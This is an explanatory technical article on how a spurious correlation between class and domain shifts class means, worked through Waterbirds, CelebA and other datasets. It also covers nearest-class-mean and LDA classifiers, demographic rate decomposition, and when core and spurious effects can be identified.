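# How Spurious Correlation Between Class and Domain Distorts Class Means in Classification

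## What are class means, domains and spurious correlations?

In classification, a class mean, also called a centroid or prototype, is the average of the feature vectors of all training samples with the same label. Some classifiers rely almost entirely on class means, assigning each new sample to the class with the closest mean. Others start from the difference between two class means because it points from one class toward the other. Both uses assume that the average describes the class, but if most training samples of a class come from one setting, the average also describes that setting.

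Waterbirds is the usual example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which gives these counts for its 4,795 images:

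| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

So about 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear over water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers but matches them to the groups in a different order. Only the arrangement above fits both the 95% rule and the statement by Sagawa and colleagues that the 56 images are waterbirds on land.

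### The terms, on this example

The *domain* of a Waterbirds image is its background. A domain is the condition under which someone collected a sample, and in other datasets it may be a camera, a drawing style or a hospital. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from a Boston hospital's archive and 90% of the healthy patients come from Stanford's. Many papers call the domain a "spurious attribute".

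A *group* contains all samples with one combination of class and domain, so Waterbirds has four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, which follow the correlation between bird and background. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which go against it.

A *core feature*, such as the shape of a bill, belongs to the class itself, while a *spurious feature*, such as a blue background, comes from the domain. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the distribution of real-world data changes. A spurious feature can still be useful on the training set. For example, a rule could label every bird over water a waterbird and every bird over land a landbird. It would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, without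 using the bird at all. But it would get every image in both minority groups wrong, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, would be 0%.

Ordinary training does little to stop a model from learning such a rule. It uses *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses, among the available models, the one with the lowest average loss over the training samples. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every image has equal weight in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the total weight and the 3,498 landbirds on land account for 73%.

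Sagawa and colleagues divided each class in the Waterbirds test set equally between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images for a stable measurement. When they report average accuracy, they weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. This average mostly reflects the majority groups, so it can be high while worst-group accuracy is low.

The feature vectors are usually *embeddings*. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers through many layers, and its final linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of that list. The embedding is the list that enters the final layer. If $x_i$ is the embedding of sample $i$, $y_i$ its label and $n_k$ the number of samples in class $k$, the class mean is

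$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} x_i .$$

The class mean for waterbirds averages 1,113 vectors, of which 1,057 come from images with water behind the bird. The *balanced class mean* instead averages the 1,057 water vectors and the 56 land vectors separately, then takes the midpoint of the two results. Each background therefore has half the weight whatever the counts, and a single image of a waterbird on land has about 19 times the weight of one on water.

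### Two classifiers built from class means

The *nearest-class-mean classifier* assigns a sample to the class whose mean is closest:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert .$$

With two classes, the boundary between them is the flat surface that runs through the midpoint of the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. The boundary therefore depends only on the two means. Their difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ fixes its direction, and their midpoint fixes its position.

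*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) adds one more piece of information, the scatter of samples around their class mean. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe it as a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud with its own mean, while all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. That matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. LDA then scores a sample along the direction

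$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight on directions in which samples of the same class vary widely. Suppose two uncorrelated features have class means that differ by the same amount, but one has within-class variance 1 and the other has variance 4. The nearest-class-mean classifier weights them equally, while LDA gives the noisier feature a quarter of the weight of the other. If the within-class variance is the same in every direction and the classes are equally common, the two classifiers are the same.

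LDA uses the within-class covariance, not the within-group covariance. In data like Waterbirds, it therefore measures the scatter of all waterbirds together, over water and over land, so the difference between the two backgrounds counts as part of the class's scatter.

### What can change between training and use

Relying on the background reduces average accuracy only slightly as long as new images have the same mix of groups as the training set. New images can differ from the training set in more than one way, and each kind of difference has its own name and remedy.

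The mix of groups can change while the distribution within each group stays the same, which Yang and colleagues call subpopulation shift. If $P_g$ is the distribution of samples in group $g$, the training data come from the mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the later data from $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$. In the Waterbirds training set, the weights are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 3.8% for landbirds on water, 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 22.0% for waterbirds on water. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water. The error under any mix is a weighted average of the group errors, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy any mix can produce, reached when the mix contains only the worst group. A classifier with 80% worst-group accuracy therefore has at least 80% accuracy under every reweighting of the groups.

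The features within a group can also change, which changes $P_g$. For example, photographs of waterbirds over water might be taken with a new camera or at dusk. FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, has both this problem and the previous one. According to Li and colleagues, its groups are regions of the world whose proportions shift, and its test images were also taken at different times from the training images. Worst-group accuracy on the old groups does not guarantee any level of accuracy after the features change.

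The test data may also come from a new domain that has no training samples. In Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, and each hospital's way of staining slides affects how its images look. Research on this problem is called domain generalisation. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish it from the study of spurious correlations, where the training set typically contains examples of every test group, but in very unequal numbers. The difference matters for corrections that reweight the training samples, because no choice of weights can make up for a domain that has no samples.

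In a borderline case, every class and every domain appears in training but some combinations do not. Kirichenko and colleagues created this case by deleting both minority groups from Waterbirds, leaving waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. Formally, this is still a change of mix, with some training weights equal to zero, but in practice it is much closer to a missing domain.

Most of the theory about shifted class means concerns a change of mix, which covers more than the correlation between class and domain. Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlation from class imbalance (one label is much more common) and attribute imbalance (one domain is much more common). They mark all three as present in Waterbirds, where 77% of the training images are of landbirds and 74% show land. A model with two equally common classes and two equally common domains helps show what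 the correlation does by itself.

### The running model

Let the class be $y = +1$ or $-1$ and the domain $a = +1$ or $-1$, each value equally likely. On the bird example, $y=+1$ means waterbird and $a=+1$ means water. The domain agrees with the class, $a = y$, with probability $p$. This $p$ is the *majority share*, the share of each class that lies in its usual domain. The feature vector is

$$x = y\,m_c + a\,m_s + \varepsilon ,$$

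where $m_c$ and $m_s$ are fixed vectors at right angles to each other and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, independent of $y$ and $a$. Call this the running model.

Changing the class while the domain stays fixed moves the mean of $x$ by the *core difference*, $\Delta_{\text{core}} = 2m_c$. Changing the domain while the class stays fixed moves it by the *spurious difference*, $\Delta_{\text{spur}} = 2m_s$. The four groups are round clouds of equal spread, centred at the corners of a rectangle, $m_c+m_s$, $m_c-m_s$, $-m_c+m_s$ and $-m_c-m_s$. The majority groups are at two opposite corners and the minority groups are at the other two. Changing $p$ changes only the mix of the four groups, not where they are centred.

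The correlation between class and domain is $\rho = 2p-1$. The product $ya$ equals $+1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise, so its average is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. This average is the correlation because $y$ and $a$ both have mean 0 and variance 1. Waterbirds has $p = 0.95$, so $\rho = 0.9$. Several papers instead write $\rho$ for the majority share. When Li and colleagues set $\rho = 0.9$ in their Gaussian example, they mean that 90% of samples follow the correlation, which is a correlation of 0.8.

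The running model closely resembles one that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) simulated in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They gave each sample 100 core features centred on $y$ and 100 spurious features centred on $a$, with separate noise variances for the two blocks. To make the spurious features more informative, they set the core variance to 100 and the spurious variance to 1. The running model instead has a single noise level and expresses the strength of each signal through the lengths of $m_c$ and $m_s$. For LDA this is only a change of units, since rescaling the features doesn't change its predictions. The nearest-class-mean classifier depends on distances, so the choice of units is an assumption that can change its predictions.

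The additive form implies that water shifts the embeddings of a gull and a sparrow by the same vector, and that the groups differ in nothing else. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real groups can differ in other ways, such as how many wrong labels they contain. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues gives some support for additivity on Waterbirds. They fed a trained network the full images, the birds alone on grey and the backgrounds alone, and found that the class score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for its two parts. But the scores are only a few weighted sums of the embedding, so the embedding as a whole could still be less additive.

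### Other datasets

Few datasets have a single majority share that holds for every class.

- **CelebA** consists of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with hair colour (blond or not) as the class and gender as the domain. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. About 94% of the blond people are women, but the non-blond people divide almost evenly between the genders, so only one of the two classes has a strong usual domain.

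- **ColorMNIST** is a set of coloured handwritten digits. In the version that Kirichenko and colleagues use, there are five classes, each a pair of digits, and five colours; each class has its own colour with a probability that the experimenter chooses, and the remaining digits get one of the other colours at random.

- **MultiNLI** contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The domain is the presence of a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Negation occurs in 16% of the contradictions and in 2 to 3% of the other two classes, so it is a sign of contradiction even though most contradictions lack it.

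- **CivilComments** is a set of online comments with the labels toxic and non-toxic, and its domains are mentions of eight identities, among them male, female, Muslim and Black. A comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. Counts that Kirichenko and colleagues give imply that 58% of the toxic comments and 38% of the non-toxic ones mention some identity, which is a much weaker correlation than in Waterbirds.

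- **CheXpert** holds over 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford, with the labels ill and not ill. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, treat it as a dataset without a specified spurious attribute, and for measuring worst-group accuracy they take over the groups of Yang and colleagues, which combine the label with the patient's race and gender.

Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert as cases of imbalance rather than spurious correlation. A gain in worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, for example, does not necessarily mean that a method has removed a correlation between class and domain.

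## How far does the correlation move the class means?

A class mean is a weighted average of group means. Suppose class $k$ has $n_k$ training samples and $n_{k,a}$ of them come from domain $a$. Adding up the samples one domain at a time gives

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_a n_{k,a}\,\mu_{k,a} = \sum_a q_{k,a}\,\mu_{k,a}, \qquad q_{k,a} = \frac{n_{k,a}}{n_k},$$

where $\mu_{k,a}$ is the mean of one group and $q_{k,a}$ is the share of class $k$ that lies in domain $a$. This is only bookkeeping, and it holds for any features. On Waterbirds, the mean of waterbirds over water has a weight of 95% in the waterbird mean, and the mean of waterbirds over land has a weight of 5%. For landbirds the weights are the other way round.

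### The shift in the running model

In the running model, the group with class $y$ and domain $a$ has mean $y\,m_c + a\,m_s$. The first term is the same in both groups of a class, so averaging doesn't change it. The second term becomes $m_s$ times the average of $a$ within the class. For $y=+1$ that average is $p-(1-p) = \rho$, and for $y=-1$ it is $-\rho$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y\,(m_c + \rho\, m_s), \qquad \mu_+ - \mu_- = \Delta_{\text{core}} + \rho\,\Delta_{\text{spur}} .$$

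Li and colleagues use the same class mean in *Let Samples Speak*, with $\rho$ standing for the majority share.

At $\rho = 0$, the spurious part of the difference between class means is zero, however strongly the background affects the features. The difference reaches $\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}}$ at $\rho = 1$, a case that Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. When the minority groups are practically empty, each class mean is the mean of a single group. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water differ in both bird and background, so the two differences add up.

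Take $m_c = (1, 0)$ and $m_s = (0, 2)$, so that the first coordinate describes the bird and the second the background, and let $p = 0.95$. Waterbirds have group means $(1, 2)$ over water and $(1, -2)$ over land. Their class mean is

$$0.95\,(1,2) + 0.05\,(1,-2) = (1,\ 1.8).$$

The landbird mean is $(-1, -1.8)$, and the difference between the class means is $(2,\ 3.6)$. With balanced data, the class means would be $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their difference would be $(2, 0)$. So the correlation turns the line between the class means by 61 degrees toward the background axis. A much weaker correlation causes most of this turn. With $p = 0.75$, the difference is $(2, 2)$ and the turn is 45 degrees, while a perfect correlation turns the line by only 63 degrees.

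Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse nearly the same Gaussian model, with noise variance 1. They measure the imbalance by the ratio $\tau$ of majority to minority samples, which converts to $\rho = (\tau-1)/(\tau+1)$; Waterbirds has $\tau \approx 19$. They point out that the core and spurious vectors need not be at right angles, and the shift formula holds either way. If the vectors aren't at right angles, $\rho\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ has a component along the core direction, so it also changes the distance between the classes in that direction.

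### Classes with unequal shares

Real classes rarely mirror each other as exactly as in the model. If the effects of class and domain still add up, moving a fraction of a class from one domain to the other moves its mean by that fraction of $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. The general formula is therefore

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \Delta_{\text{core}} + \big[P(a{=}1 \mid \text{class } 1) - P(a{=}1 \mid \text{class } 0)\big]\,\Delta_{\text{spur}} .$$

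The bracket is a difference of shares, which anyone can compute from group counts without training a model. The supplement of *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without domain labels, lists the counts for each split of three datasets. Its coloured-digit dataset has two classes, digits up to 4 and digits above 4. The counts give these differences:

| Dataset and split | Domain | Share in class 1 | Share in class 0 | Difference |
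|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training | water | 0.950 (waterbirds) | 0.050 (landbirds) | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds, test | water | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| CelebA, training | women | 0.943 (blond) | 0.517 (not blond) | 0.43 |
| CelebA, test | women | 0.932 | 0.565 | 0.37 |
| Coloured digits, training | red | 0.991 (above 4) | 0.010 (up to 4) | 0.98 |

In CelebA, almost all of the shift is in one class. Relative to a balanced class, the mean for blond people moves $0.89\,m_s$ toward women, while the mean for everyone else moves only $0.03\,m_s$. The midpoint between the class means therefore moves by $0.46\,m_s$. In the running model and on Waterbirds, the midpoint stays in place because the two class means move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

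The shift depends on the difference of shares, which does not always equal the correlation coefficient. The two agree in the running model, where both classes and both domains are equally common. In the CelebA training set, the correlation between hair colour and gender is only 0.31, while the share difference is 0.43. For Waterbirds, the values are 0.87 and 0.90. Only the shares within each class enter the formula, so a rare class doesn't by itself produce a shift. A common domain doesn't separate the classes either. If 74% of both waterbirds and landbirds were over land, both means would move toward land by the same amount and their difference would remain $\Delta_{\text{core}}$.

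### Why more data from the same source does not help

In the worked example, the second coordinate of the waterbird mean is 1.8. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 1,113 waterbirds, the sample mean of that coordinate has a standard error of about 0.04. A hundred times as many waterbirds from the same source would reduce the standard error to 0.004, but the estimate would still converge to 1.8 rather than the balanced value of 0, because 95% of the new waterbirds would also be over water.

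The mean of 1.8 is correct for the population that produced the training set. If a camera at a lake will keep photographing waterbirds over water 95% of the time, a balanced mean would describe its pictures worse. The shift is a bias only relative to a population with a different correlation, $\rho'$. The bias of the mean for class $y$ is then $y(\rho - \rho')\,m_s$, with $\rho' = 0$ for a balanced population.

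*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses the Waterbirds training images as the source population and the combined validation and test images, 6,993 in all, as the target population. By the counts in *ExMap*, the target has exactly 775 waterbirds over each background, so its waterbird mean is a balanced mean. The training mean for waterbirds is biased by about $0.9\,m_s$ relative to the target and unbiased relative to the source. On CelebA, the official test split keeps most of the correlation, so class means from the training images would be only slightly biased for the test images, even though the mean for blond people is far from its balanced value.

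### The scatter within a class

The correlation also changes how widely the samples of a class scatter around their mean. Within a class, the covariance is the average covariance inside the groups plus the covariance of the group means around the class mean. In the running model the groups contribute $\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The group means of a class differ only through $a$, so the other contribution is $m_s m_s^\top$ times the variance of $a$ within the class. Since $a^2 = 1$ always and the average of $a$ is $\pm\rho$, that variance is $1-\rho^2$, which gives

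$$\operatorname{Cov}(x \mid y) = \sigma^2 I + (1-\rho^2)\, m_s m_s^\top .$$

The added term is largest at $\rho = 0$ and approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. In the worked example it adds $0.19 \times 4 = 0.76$ to the variance of the second coordinate. Almost all of this comes from the minority group, the waterbirds over land, which are centred 3.8 units from the class mean and contribute 0.72. The waterbirds over water are centred 0.2 units from the mean and contribute 0.04.

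Along the spurious direction, the domain adds $\lVert m_s\rVert^2$ to the variance of the whole dataset, whatever the correlation is. A fraction $\rho^2$ of this variance comes from the shift in the class means, and the rest is the covariance term within the classes. A stronger correlation therefore moves variance from within the classes to between them.

This matters for LDA, which reduces the weight of directions with large within-class scatter. The last two columns below give the weight on the background coordinate divided by the weight on the bird coordinate, for $m_c = (1,0)$, $m_s = (0,2)$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

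| $p$ | $\rho$ | Difference of class means | Variance added within a class | Weight ratio, nearest class mean | Weight ratio, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | (2, 3.6) | 0.76 | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| 1.00 | 1 | (2, 4) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At a moderate correlation, LDA removes most of the effect of the shift, but at a perfect correlation it removes none. Park and colleagues' formula for the trained classifier, $\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}})$ with $\Sigma$ the within-group covariance, applies to the last row, where the correlation is perfect. Each class then consists of one group, so the within-class and within-group covariances are the same. They acknowledge that extreme correlation is a strong assumption and rely on experiments for weaker correlations. In those cases, the LDA direction needs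 both the factor $\rho$ on the mean difference and the extra term in the covariance.

### When class and domain effects do not add up

So far a change of background has moved every bird's features by the same vector. Without that assumption there is no single $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ or $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, since the difference between the classes may depend on the domain. An exact decomposition still exists:

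$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \sum_a \frac{q_{1,a}+q_{0,a}}{2}\,\big(\mu_{1,a}-\mu_{0,a}\big) \;+\; \sum_a \big(q_{1,a}-q_{0,a}\big)\,\frac{\mu_{1,a}+\mu_{0,a}}{2}.$$

The first sum compares the classes within each domain and weights each comparison by that domain's average share. The second sum multiplies the difference in each domain's share by that domain's average mean. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the identity, because the cross terms cancel. If the effects are additive, the first sum reduces to $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ and the second to the share difference times $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$.

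The formula comes from demography. Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to explain differences between two rates. Two populations may have different death rates because people of the same age die at different rates, or because one population is older, and the formula measures how much each reason contributes. Here the populations are the classes, the age groups are the domains, and the death rate is a coordinate of the embedding. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, note that her method needs only the rates and proportions, not individual records. Four group means and four counts are therefore enough for Waterbirds.

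Kitagawa's outcomes were binary, such as dead or alive, while embeddings are continuous. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression-based method that covers continuous outcomes. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives Kitagawa's result when the outcome is binary and the explanatory variables are categories. The formula above uses Kitagawa's algebra, but in their terminology it is an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition with domains as the categories.

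The average shares are a choice, and other choices are just as exact. One can weight the within-domain differences by the shares of class 1, provided that the second sum then uses the domain means of class 0, or the other way round. When the effects add up, every choice gives the same split. When they don't, the split can change a lot. Suppose one feature detects floating birds, with a mean of 3 for waterbirds over water, 1 for waterbirds over land and 0 for landbirds anywhere. With shares of 95% and 5%, the class means are 2.9 and 0. The difference of 2.9 then splits as follows:

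| Shares that weight the within-domain differences | Part from class differences | Part from domain shares |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds' shares | 2.9 | 0 |
| Average shares | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Landbirds' shares | 1.1 | 1.8 |

With the same data, the domain part could therefore be zero or 62% of the difference. Kitagawa also had a three-component version, which keeps the disputed amount separate. With landbirds as the reference, it gives 1.1 for the class differences, 0 for the shares and 1.8 for the interaction, which arises only because the shares and the class differences vary together. Using the average shares instead adds half of the interaction to each of the other two components.

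Which split is right depends on its intended use and can't be determined from the data alone. To find how the classes would differ in a balanced population, each domain should have weight one half, which gives the difference between the balanced class means. On Waterbirds, Kitagawa's average weights are the same, because 95% and 5% average to 50%. On CelebA, her weights are instead 73% for women and 27% for men, so her first sum mostly describes how blond women differ from other women.

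### The same shift in statistics

Statisticians call this shift confounding. A comparison between two groups is confounded when a third variable differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Here the class defines the groups, the domain is the third variable and a feature is the outcome. The shift formula multiplies a share difference by $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, one factor for each condition, so the shift is zero if either factor is zero. The U.S. Census Bureau's 1993 manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives an example in which the first factor is small. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the racial composition hardly changed. Likewise, a background can dominate the embeddings without separating the class means if it is equally common in both classes.

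In regression the equivalent is omitted-variable bias. If one regresses a feature on both $y$ and $a$ in the running model, the coefficients are the corresponding entries of $m_c$ and $m_s$. If one leaves out $a$, the coefficient on $y$ becomes

$$m_c + \delta\, m_s ,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope from regressing $a$ on $y$. In the running model $\delta = \rho$. With classes and domains coded as 0 and 1, $\delta$ is exactly the difference of shares, which is why the share difference and not the correlation coefficient sets the size of the shift.

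There are two traditional ways to deal with a confounder. Standardisation averages the within-category outcomes using the same fixed weights for both groups. The balanced class mean is a standardised mean with equal weights. The other method compares the groups within each category and combines the comparisons, usually by regression. Keiding and Clayton, both biostatisticians, trace the present dominance of regression in their fields to a shift in emphasis from standardisation to within-category comparison.

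If the effects of class and domain are additive, balanced means and regression both recover $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. If class and domain interact, the results differ because regression weights the domains differently. Controlling for background with a least-squares regression on class and domain, without an interaction term, gives most weight to domains where both classes are well represented. With the Waterbirds counts, the comparison over water gets 74% of the weight and the comparison over land gets 26%. For the floating-bird feature, this gives a class difference of about 2.5, whereas the balanced means give 2.0.

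None of this establishes causation. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the Oaxaca–Blinder method to UK mental health gaps, notes that the decomposition assumes no causal order and that its unexplained part includes unobserved factors. The within-domain class difference can also include such factors. Blond and non-blond women may differ in age or make-up as well as hair colour, and the decomposition counts all of these as class differences.

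### Many classes and many domains

With more than two classes, the decomposition applies to each pair. If the group means have the additive form $\mu_{k,d} = c_k + s_d$, where $c_k$ depends only on the class and $s_d$ only on the domain, the difference between classes $j$ and $k$ is

$$\mu_j - \mu_k = (c_j - c_k) + \sum_d (q_{j,d} - q_{k,d})\, s_d .$$

With two domains, every pair of classes shifts along the same line. With more domains, different pairs can shift in different directions. Take $K$ classes of coloured digits, where each class has its own colour with probability $p$ and each of the other $K-1$ colours equally often. The spurious part for classes $j$ and $k$ is then

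$$\frac{Kp-1}{K-1}\,(s_j - s_k),$$

which reduces to the factor $2p-1$ when $K=2$. For five classes it is zero at $p = 0.2$, where all colours are equally common in every class. A majority share of 50% means no correlation with two colours, but with five it already gives a factor of 0.375.

The shift can also affect some pairs of classes much more than others. In MultiNLI, the share of samples with negation words is 13 or 14 percentage points higher for contradictions than for the other two classes. The mean for contradictions therefore moves away from each of the other means by 13 or 14% of the negation difference, while the other two means barely move relative to each other.

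Park and colleagues reduce many classes and domains to one core vector and one spurious vector. They take the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences between group means, then average over the pairs. This keeps the sizes of the differences but discards their signs, so the two vectors no longer add up to any class-mean difference. Kitagawa's method uses separate average weights for each pair of classes. With three or more classes, if the effects interact, the core part from class 1 to class 2 plus the core part from class 2 to class 3 need not equal the core part from class 1 to class 3. Balanced means avoid this because each class has the same balanced mean in every pair.

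A sample can also have several domains at once. Urbancars, another dataset in *ExMap*, has two classes, city cars and country cars, and each image has a background and an additional object, each typical of either the city or the country. If their effects are additive, each attribute contributes its share difference times its spurious difference to the shift. *ExMap* also includes versions with a single attribute, made by merging the eight groups into four. In the version that keeps only the background attribute, averaging over the two backgrounds removes the background's part of the shift, but the object's part remains in the supposed core difference wherever city cars and country cars still appear with different objects.

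## When can the core part be separated from the spurious part?

The difference between the two class means is a single vector, $\Delta_{\text{core}} + \rho\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, in which both $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ are unknown. Knowing $\rho$ from the group counts isn't enough to separate them, because for any guess at $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, some $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ gives the same total. Statisticians call this a problem of *identification*. A quantity is identified if only one value of it fits the distribution that the samples come from. If two values fit, more data from the same distribution can't decide between them. Domain labels help because they replace two class means with up to four group means.

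### From four groups to two

In the running example, waterbirds have means $(1,2)$ over water and $(1,-2)$ over land, and landbirds have means $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. When all four groups are present, we can separate the core part from the spurious part by subtracting group means. The waterbird and landbird means differ by $(2,0)$ over either background, and the water and land means differ by $(0,4)$ for either bird.

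The additive model has only three free vectors (a common centre and the two differences), so the fourth mean provides a check. The *interaction contrast* is the class difference over water minus the class difference over land:

$$(\mu_{+,+} - \mu_{-,+}) - (\mu_{+,-} - \mu_{-,-}).$$

The first subscript is the class and the second is the domain. The contrast is zero if the class and domain effects are additive. For the floating-bird feature, which is 3 for waterbirds over water, 1 for waterbirds over land, and 0 for landbirds over either, the contrast is (3 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 2. Even when the contrast is not zero, the four groups are enough to compute the difference between the balanced means.

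Now remove the waterbirds over land. The class difference over water and the background difference for landbirds are still there to read off, but treating them as *the* core and spurious differences requires an assumption: that a change of background moves waterbirds exactly as it moves landbirds. Under that assumption the missing mean is

$$\mu_{+,-} = \mu_{+,+} - \mu_{-,+} + \mu_{-,-} = (1,2) - (-1,2) + (-1,-2) = (1,-2),$$

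which is correct in the running model. For the floating-bird feature, the same sum gives 3 when the true value is 1, and nothing in the three remaining groups would reveal the error.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use the same signed sum for Waterbirds with the same group missing, and extend it from means to whole distributions. They assume that the logarithm of each group's density is one function of the image for the bird plus another for the background, up to a normalising constant. The running model has this form because expanding $\lVert x - y\,m_c - a\,m_s\rVert^2$ gives no term that involves $x$, $y$ and $a$ together. They prove that if a model of this form matches the three observed groups, it also matches the fourth. This holds because the model's functions can differ from the true ones only by a constant in each observed group, so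 their signed sum for the missing group is also right up to a constant, which normalisation removes. For Gaussian groups with equal covariance, their assumption is the same as additive means, so the floating-bird feature breaks it too.

Three groups can also be useful in practice. On ColorMNIST with one group missing from training, Park and colleagues reached 59.6% worst-group accuracy with their embedding penalty, compared with 9.7% for ordinary training.

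With only the two majority groups, the data give $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Their difference, $(2,4)$, is $\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and at least two splits fit it:

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Core difference | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Spurious difference | (0, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Waterbirds over water (observed) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Landbirds over land (observed) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
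| Waterbirds over land (missing) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Landbirds over water (missing) | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |

Both splits satisfy every assumption of the running model, including the right angle between $m_c$ and $m_s$, and both produce the same training distribution. But the two missing groups swap positions from one split to the other, so a classifier that uses only the first coordinate does well on both groups under split A and badly on both under split B.

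There are infinitely many other splits. If the two differences must be at right angles, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ can lie anywhere on the circle that has $(0,0)$ and $(2,4)$ at opposite ends of a diameter. Without that condition, it can be any vector. The same ambiguity arises in Waterbirds with both minority groups deleted, which Kirichenko and colleagues tried. If a network does well on the missing groups, the information must come from a source other than the labelled training images, such as pretraining on other photographs.

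### More classes and more domains

Agricultural statisticians have long faced the same problem when comparing treatments, such as fertilisers, on plots in different fields, because not every field receives every treatment. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, write the yield of a plot as a treatment effect plus a field effect plus noise. This is the additive model, with treatments as classes, fields as domains and the yield as one coordinate of the embedding.

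Adding a constant to every class effect and subtracting it from every domain effect leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the separate effects are never identified. At most, we can estimate the differences between classes. Which differences we can estimate depends on a graph that has a point for each class and each domain, and a line for each sample connecting its class to its domain. Every class difference is estimable if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that there is a path along the lines between any two points. If the graph splits into two pieces, adding a constant to the class effects in just one piece and subtracting it from the domain effects there changes the class differences between the pieces but not the predictions.

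With three Waterbirds groups, the drawing is the chain waterbird–water–landbird–land. The two majority groups alone give two separate lines.

Suppose there are three classes (gulls, sparrows and owls) and three domains (water, city and forest). Gulls appear over water and in the city, sparrows in the city and the forest, and owls only in the forest. Gulls and owls never share a domain, but sparrows share one with each, so we can find the gull–owl difference by adding the gull–sparrow difference in the city to the sparrow–owl difference in the forest. Without the forest sparrows, we can still estimate the gull–sparrow difference, but owls no longer share a domain with any other class, so any part of their mean could be due to the forest.

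Connecting $K$ classes and $D$ domains takes at least $K + D - 1$ groups. For 100 classes and six domains, 105 of the 600 possible groups are enough, provided they link all the classes and domains together. With two attributes, the condition that Mahajan and colleagues give for reaching an unseen group is equivalent to requiring that its class and domain lie in the same connected piece. They also prove that the additive assumption alone does not allow any method to extrapolate to groups that fail this condition.

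### Someone has to choose the nuisance

None of this shows which difference is causal, or even which one to call core. If we swap the names of $y$ and $a$ in the running model, so that the background becomes the class and the bird becomes the domain, the four group means are still the same four points. Bailey and Cameron's equation is also symmetric in its two factors. They regard the fields as a nuisance because the experiment is meant to compare treatments, but someone comparing the fields could use the same yields and regard the fertiliser as the nuisance.

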